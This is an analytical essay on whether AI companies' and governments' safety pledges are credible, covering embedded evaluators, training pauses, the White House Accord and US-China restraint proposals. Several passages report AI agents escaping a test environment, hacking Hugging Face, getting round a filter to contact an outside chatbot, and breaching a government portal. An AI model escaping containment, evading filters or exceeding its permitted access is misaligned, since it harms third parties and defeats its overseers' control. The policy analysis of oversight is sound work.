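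The audit measured what companies wrote in their policies, not what they did. Outsiders can check a company's behaviour more easily when a promise is tied to a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety information about the model roughly three weeks later. Sixty British politicians then accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which it denied. Access for government testers was harder to track. In 2023 leading companies promised to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had allowed testing before release.

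Promises about a company's internal resources are harder still to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who had led the team, resigned in 2024 and claimed that OpenAI hadn't kept the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% for safety work. Outsiders couldn't check Leike's claim, because only people inside OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power. "Safety work" is broader than one team's work, so OpenAI could have met the later pledge without giving the team what it was promised.

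### Letting evaluators in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated, and spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI systems whose judgment they considered much worse than their own.

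Amodei cited this incident when he called for slower progress in September. He also proposed a way to check whether companies kept their promises. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and would report incidents. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever others did. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quoted Altman's reply that it was a great idea "and we will do the same".

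Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. In October Anthropic gave METR much wider access. The table compares the terms of that access, from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, with those OpenAI agreed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The OpenAI terms come from Mother Jones and from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

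| | METR at Anthropic | Four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | Different for each group; METR starts with one large training run |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons |
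| Conversations with staff | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | OpenAI approves in advance whom Apollo and Transluce can talk to |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, with redactions; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Reuters had reported earlier in October that both companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to what Amodei promised, but its other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need permission to publish.

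OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's work lasts four months and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, so neither is "ongoing". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. According to thezvi, none is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

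The difference matters because a clean report should reassure a rival only to the extent that the evaluators were likely to find a problem. Suppose the receiver in the running example is a competitor that thinks there is a 35% chance that a company is cheating, and can trust the company once that estimate falls to 20%. If evaluators would catch 30% of cheats, a clean report lowers the estimate only to about 27%, and the competitor should keep hedging. If they would catch 80%, it lowers the estimate to about 10%. They would have to catch at least 54% for a clean report to lower the estimate to 20%.

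Critics noticed the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms within a day, because both were public. So far, the result for OpenAI has been bad publicity. Employees could put more pressure on the company, but they may hesitate. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluations are less useful when staff are afraid to talk to evaluators.

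### Pauses that rivals cannot see

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also stopped some of its training. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for its coming products for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got round a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

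These were not assurances to competitors, and a competitor can learn little from them about OpenAI's intentions. A company that cared only about winning would also want to stop its agents from breaking into other people's computers, since that could lead to lawsuits and regulation. Competitors had only OpenAI's word for the training pauses, but they could see that OpenAI had not released the new model, and withholding a finished product presumably meant giving up revenue.

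Anthropic announced a more deliberate delay on 30 November. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account of Amodei's essay on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he called the six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead.

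At the same time, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later models. Many researchers fear that AI systems will soon be able to improve themselves with little human involvement, faster than anyone can check the results. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer almost too small to discuss. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. The waiting periods would then total 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under Amodei's own proposal to Congress. Anthropic describes its version as an experiment and a first step.

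Investors didn't treat the package as a serious sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, from Reuters). Share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought caution would help the company in the long run. But if caution is good for business, the delay is weaker evidence of restraint.

No outsider could confirm from a distance that Anthropic wasn't training the next Claude in December. A company that was short of chips or had technical trouble could also describe its delay as a choice. METR's staff inside Anthropic would probably notice a large training run, so a public statement from them would be much better evidence than Amodei's essay. The 14-day rule would be harder for them to check, because it depends on what thousands of employees use a model for and on what counts as safety research, which Anthropic exempts.

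Competitors have shown little sign so far of slowing down in return. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown but before he announced the delay. This suggests that the essay alone had little effect on Google's releases, but it does not show how Google will respond to the delay.

### The White House Accord and the penalty for a broken promise

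On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists several executives who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

The signatories promised to "implement robust internal controls" over their models and to empower an internal team to check that these controls work. They also promised to have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess them and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. They would do this "regardless of whether this is required of companies", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

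None of this obliges a company to slow down or hold anything back, so the Accord gives competitors little assurance. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It repeats some weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 promises. Nobody has defined "robust", and the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and decide what to show it.

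The Accord may even have made a stronger promise easier to forget. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators in November, it said their work supported its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's terms may well satisfy the Accord, but they don't satisfy the pledge Altman made 17 days before the Accord. As thezvi noticed, OpenAI's announcement did not mention that pledge.

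The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these into law later. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Until there is a law, a company that ignores the Accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. But Trump has opposed slowing the industry, so he might not mind much if a company broke a promise in order to move faster.

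A court may impose a more serious penalty. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive because it was knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and that it has investigated the attack openly.

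If Bonta wins on that point, voluntary promises by AI companies will be partly binding in practice. OpenAI would have to pay for having misled people, even though no court would have ordered it to keep its word. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation. That is trivial for a single broken promise, but it would come to $2.5 billion if a judge counted a million violations.

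This kind of penalty would help competitors only indirectly. The state is suing on behalf of the public, and a competitor that had slowed down because it trusted OpenAI would get nothing. The case also concerns OpenAI's many specific claims about safeguards, not a promise to slow down. A win for California could lead companies to promise less, because a company that never says it will pause can't mislead anyone by continuing.

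## Pledges by states about advanced AI

A company that loses the race to build advanced AI may lose its business, but a government that expected to lose to a rival country might fear for the nation's survival and attack while it still had a chance. The leading country therefore has good reason to promise not to abuse its position. This is the commitment problem in Fearon's example of a rising power, though the shift in power could be much larger.

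In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could make a promise of restraint believable. They consider the possibility that it will build AI that outperforms people at most mental work well before other countries do. This could give it a decisive strategic advantage, which they define as the ability to get its way through every kind of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. They call using this advantage to threaten another country's survival "trampling". A promise of restraint is a promise not to trample rivals even if the government easily could.

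American companies do most of the work on advanced AI, but rivals may not distinguish them from the government. When DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the world's best players at the board game Go, Chinese military writers treated the private company's achievement as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite. If Beijing thinks Washington can take over whatever the companies build, a company's own pledge will do little to reassure it.

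### Whether anyone could dominate through AI

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power may be impossible. The state leading in AI would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest doubt that AI could do this. If a rival could launch 200 nuclear warheads and the leading state's weapons stopped 99% of them, two would still get through on average, and few governments would accept the loss of two cities in exchange for world domination.

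In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr gives different reasons for doubt. He expects AI to advance in many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others. Even a brilliant machine would need years to turn its ideas into tested discoveries and manufactured goods. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate the rest. A gradual shift in power would also be less dangerous. In the earlier example, the declining state had no reason to attack when its rival gained only four percentage points a year.

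A government acts on what it believes, so it could start a war over an AI advantage that would never have materialised. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China is close to doing this. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most accounts, Chinese experts see a long contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if one side came to expect a sudden leap in AI capability.

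### Patell and Guest's model

The model has two countries, a leader and a rival, and three steps:

1. The leader learns whether it is restrained or aggressive, which the rival cannot see. It then chooses how costly a signal of restraint to send.
2. The rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits.
3. If the rival waited, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

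Patell and Guest use letters for the payoffs. The numbers below are one possible set of values, chosen to match the receiver in the running example. Hedging here means attacking.

| Outcome, before any signalling costs | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| The rival waits and the leader holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival waits and the leader dominates it | 0 | 50 | −100 |

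The threshold is again 20%, so without a signal a rival that starts at 35% attacks.

A sunk cost can't show that a leader is restrained here. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent an attack, because it would lose 20 if attacked. An aggressive leader would accept up to 70, because it would avoid the same loss and then gain 50 from domination. The aggressive leader would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the leader incurs them whether or not it later uses its advantage.

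A state can still reassure a rival through an act that would set back an aggressive leader much more than a restrained one, such as scrapping landing craft. Such an act is harder to find in AI, because the same model can help to design a vaccine or a weapon.

Tying hands, which means accepting a penalty for breaking the promise, can still make the promise safe to trust, usually without revealing the leader's type. The penalty must be at least 50, the amount the aggressive leader would gain from domination.

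Reducible costs have the same threshold. A deposit of at least 50, which the leader recovers by holding back, would restrain it. In Patell and Guest's version, however, the leader also loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a leader that deposits 50 and isn't believed loses 70.

Patell and Guest find one case in which tying hands reveals the leader's type. The aggressive leader must prefer fighting at once to leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival might catch up and threaten it. With the numbers above, it must lose at least 20 by holding back, and the penalty for breaking the promise must be at least 70. It would then rather be attacked now than make the promise, so only a restrained leader makes the promise. This is possible in theory, but it requires an aggressor to stay silent knowing that its silence will start a war. A real aggressor would have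 strong reason to make the promise and try to avoid the penalty later.

The example also understates the harm of war. If the rival would lose 60 instead of 20 by attacking a nuclear power, it should attack only if it thought the chance of being dominated was above 60%. It might race to build its own AI even if it thought that chance was much lower, because racing is less dangerous than war. A pledge could therefore prevent an attack without slowing the race.

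### When the leader outgrows its promise

It is hard to set a large enough penalty because the gains from powerful AI might be enormous. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that matters to a government today may be trivial to one that controls powerful AI. If a country deposited 5% of its annual output and AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would be worth 0.5% of its new output.

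The audiences that might punish a broken pledge could also lose their influence. A country that dominates other governments may no longer need their cooperation, and its own voters might welcome the breach. Patell and Guest think some punishment would remain, because a country might prefer being admired for its prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt this would be enough by itself.

The other difficulty with these pledges is the type shift problem. It includes the familiar risk that a hostile leader will take over, but also the risk that the present leader will change when domination becomes possible. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of restraint under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how anyone would use it.

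Patell and Guest calculate how much risk of such a change a rival can tolerate. A rival that is certain the leader is restrained now should wait only while the chance of a change is no higher than the loss from attacking divided by the loss from being dominated. In the example, this is 20/100, or 20%.

They apply this limit to the case in which a penalty restrains both types, but it doesn't quite fit there. If the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination, it should also restrain a leader who turns aggressive later. The limit applies only if the new leader wants domination more than the old penalty allowed for, or if the penalty has since shrunk. Both seem likely enough that the warning still holds. But a penalty that survives a change of leader is more valuable than the calculation implies, which is a reason to prefer laws and deposits to personal assurances.

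### Rules, laws and deposits

In 2023, CSET applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. It listed public policy statements and votes in international bodies as ways for governments to tie their hands. Its examples of sunk costs included licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities. It counted ongoing work to verify AI systems and account for chips as an installment cost, and gave more interpretable models as an example of a reducible cost.

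If Patell and Guest are right, spending money on a testing facility or a chip register would not reassure a rival that feared domination. The register might still help, because it could show whether the leader was hiding a data centre. CSET was also concerned with broader dangers, such as two countries misreading each other's military AI and causing a crisis by accident. Signals may work better in those cases because neither side could come to dominate the world by cheating. CSET also warns that signals can conflict. American talk of "democratic AI" expresses a commitment to human rights, but may alienate partners that don't share those values.

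Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. Developers would then train their models to refuse requests to help violate that sovereignty. This would be fairly easy to announce, but current training methods don't reliably make models obey such rules. Anyone who holds a model's weights can also easily remove its refusals. The government most likely to want them removed would probably have the weights, so the rule would be more a statement of intent than a safeguard.

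Legal limits would apply to the people giving the orders. American presidents have often used force without asking Congress first. A 1973 law requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally to end hostilities within 60 days, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya didn't count as "hostilities." Patell and Guest propose requiring presidents to consult Congress before a first strike, which they define as a surprise attack, nuclear or not, meant to prevent retaliation.

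The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might fall outside that definition, because it might involve no soldiers and end within an afternoon. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances a president can notify only eight members of Congress. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules and reduce the secrecy of the programmes that would probably hold any new AI weapons. They admit that announcing new oversight of AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

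A law of this kind would help more with a change of leader than with a shift in power. A new president would inherit it and might need months to repeal it, which would give a rival some warning. But if domination looked easy and profitable, Congress might approve.

A state could in principle make its deposit as large as the prize requires. Patell and Guest's most practical version uses AI chips. The United States would house many of its chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the problem that an aggressor could get an ordinary deposit of money back and attack the next day. Because AI might make any sum look small, Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts.

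The leader might also take its chips back by force. It would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips, but a country strong enough to dominate a nuclear power might manage this. Both sides would also have to trust the host. A host friendly to the United States might hesitate to destroy the chips, while one friendly to China might find an excuse to keep them.

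Automatic penalties would remove the host's discretion. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. They compare it to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. But a switch that could disarm a superpower would be a tempting target, since a rival could trigger it by fooling the sensors even if there had been no breach.

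### Making domination impossible

A state leading in AI could avoid the problem of finding large enough penalties by making itself unable to dominate anyone. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The state might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, or AI that reliably refuses to use them regardless of what its operators want.

A rival would be reassured only if it believed that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that no others existed. Checking the known systems could expose commercial and military secrets, and ruling out hidden ones would mean tracking huge numbers of chips across the United States. Even a harmless model might lead to a discovery in physics or biology that others could turn into a weapon, or help to build a more capable successor without its limits.

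One possible technical answer to the last difficulty is to make each model refuse to work on a successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this would require AI whose goals people couldn't easily change. Many safety researchers want the opposite, because developers may need to correct a model that turns out to be dangerous. A government that reassured its rival this way could therefore make its own AI harder to control.

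Weapons that work only in defence would require less of the AI itself. Patell and Guest take this idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who called such weapons "active shields" in the 1980s. A weapon that fired only after an enemy attack would have to recognise an attack, and both sides would try to fool it. A missile that shut down when it entered a rival's airspace would only have to track its own location. The rival would still need to confirm that nobody had removed the shutdown mechanism and that ordinary missiles didn't make up most of the arsenal.

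Patell and Guest don't claim that any of these measures is ready. They describe the most ambitious ones as far outside normal national security policy, and say it is "far from obvious" that the United States should accept them. Several weaker measures might achieve more together than one alone if each closed a different route to a breach, but adding three promises that the same president could cancel would hardly help.

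### How a rival's doubts help and hurt

The model may overstate how hard reassurance is, because it assumes the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think a real rival would doubt that such an advantage was possible, that the United States was about to gain it, and that Americans would use it against anyone.

Suppose a rival puts these chances at 80%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it. Its chance of being dominated is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so it attacks. If a pledge lowered the last figure to 35%, the total would fall to just under 20% and the rival would wait. For a pledge to make the rival wait, an aggressive government must be at most about 37% as likely as a restrained one to make it. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the limit would be about 17%. A much weaker pledge can therefore succeed when the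 rival has doubts about the technology.

The benefit may disappear when it matters most. If a breakthrough raised each of the first two figures to 95%, the same rival would put the chance of being dominated at about 32%, even though its view of American intentions hadn't changed. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, a little doubt about whether technology favoured attack was enough to make both sides arm, which is another reason for caution. A rival unsure whether AI will make a first strike possible also has to wonder whether the Americans think it will.

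Doubt about how long an advantage will last is more clearly helpful. If China expected to catch up in three years, an American promise that it could trust for four would be enough.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on threats instead of pledges. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each great power would be ready to sabotage any rival that tried to gain a monopoly on highly capable AI. It might secretly spoil the training of the rival's model or, if that failed, bomb the rival's data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to nuclear deterrence and expect that no country would dare to try for a monopoly.

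This has an advantage if trust is impossible, because a threatened country doesn't need to know whether its rival is restrained. Patell and Guest say that Hendrycks and a co-author later argued that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them, but did not consider whether a leader could deliberately build that trust.

Mazarr doubts that the threats would be credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know when to attack, because AI progress has no clear threshold and intelligence about it is unreliable. Each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war over a misunderstanding. He also thinks MAIM misreads the nuclear case, in which peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after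 an attack. MAIM would instead have both sides constantly prepared to attack first.

His objections are stronger against bombing than against secret sabotage, which wouldn't have to reach every site to delay a rival. But sabotage has to be repeated, and a country that discovers it may retaliate or hide its work better.

For MAIM to work, a country that slows down under threat must also believe its rival's promise not to sabotage it anyway or use the pause to take the lead. Pauly's assurance dilemma suggests that preparations to attack would make that promise harder to believe.

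Mazarr proposes that the United States and China publicly commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would promise not to attack if it falls behind, whereas in Patell and Guest's proposal the leading country promises not to exploit its lead. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own. He treats the promises as a base for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons.

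Most of his plan doesn't depend on what the other side says. He wants better intelligence on foreign AI, continued investment so that the United States doesn't fall far behind, and above all resilience, which includes spreading out and protecting data centres, defending power and water systems, and keeping the ability to retaliate. In the earlier example, if such measures cut the rival's loss under domination from 100 to 50, the rival should wait unless it put the chance of aggression above 40%. A rival that initially put the chance at 35% would then have reason to wait even without a pledge.

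Following Mazarr's advice may be the most dependable way to keep the peace, since each country can build its own defences without trusting anyone. But it isn't a way to slow down, because both countries would keep investing to stay level, and each might see the other's investment as an attempt to get ahead.

### What governments have promised so far

The best-known government statements on military AI concern how armed forces should use it, and none includes a promise to hold back if one country pulls far ahead. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which it revised that November. Governments that endorsed it agreed that they should test military AI carefully, have senior officials oversee its most serious uses, and be able to switch off systems that don't work as intended. More than 50 had endorsed it by late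 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding and includes no inspections. It may have helped allies agree on good practice, but it gave America's main rivals little reason to feel safer.

The February version also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Peru on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had said much the same in 2022.

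This commitment to have a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons is probably sincere, because few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. But it is little evidence of whether either government is aggressive, since an aggressor would also want to make that decision itself. The commitment is also almost impossible to check. An inspector could confirm that a person has to give the order, but not how far that person relies on an AI system's warning that missiles are on the way.

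### The American and Chinese dialogue

Trump and Xi went a little further at the White House in September 2026. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), said the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and claimed that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese version called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

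Neither announcement included a promise to slow down or to hold back from using a lead. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). There was little reason to doubt this clear public statement against restraint.

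The incident channel could still prevent some wars. AI agents have already broken into systems their developers never meant them to touch, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions Australia's claim that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did this to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for an attack. A message calling it an accident would prove little by itself, because an attacker would send the same one. It would be more convincing if it explained how to stop the agent and arrived before the Chinese had noticed the break-in.

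Much of this remains to be worked out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to share. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

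Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. He said that "no major military operation" should begin without it (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement, and it is mildly encouraging that the idea survived a change of American president.

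The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which could refer to any kind of AI. The American promise came mainly from a television interview, and no text defined "major" or "involved", so a general who approved a list of a thousand targets chosen by a machine would be involved. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. The command gives the military a reason to interpret the agreement loosely, though it wouldn't necessarily break it.

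A promise to keep humans involved would not address the fear of domination, even if it were kept perfectly, because a human president could give the order to dominate. American officials did little to calm that fear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that when Bessent was asked how the agreement fitted with the AI race, he said "We must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who believed him would conclude that the prize was enormous, and therefore that an American promise of restraint would be believable only if breaking it carried an enormous penalty.

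American policy sent a similar message. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent's own department had helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Washington may see no conflict between limiting a rival's AI and cooperating on safety, but Chinese leaders could easily see the restrictions as preparation for the lead they would have most reason to fear. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, though Xi still gave Trump a warm welcome.

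Trump offered one broad assurance in Shenzhen. "As long as you and I are in charge", he told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi may well believe that Trump wants good relations, but the assurance lasts only as long as both men stay in power, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.
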